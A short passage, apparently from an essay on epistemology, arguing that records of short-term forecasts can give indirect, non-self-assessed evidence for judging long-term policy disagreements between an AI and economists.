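Elga's difficulty is less serious when the two sides still agree on a lot. An AI and a group of economists who disagree about a policy's effects over 30 years may also disagree about its effects next year, and next year's figures will show who was closer. A record of such forecasts is only indirect evidence about the 30-year question, but it doesn't rely on either side to judge its own accuracy.
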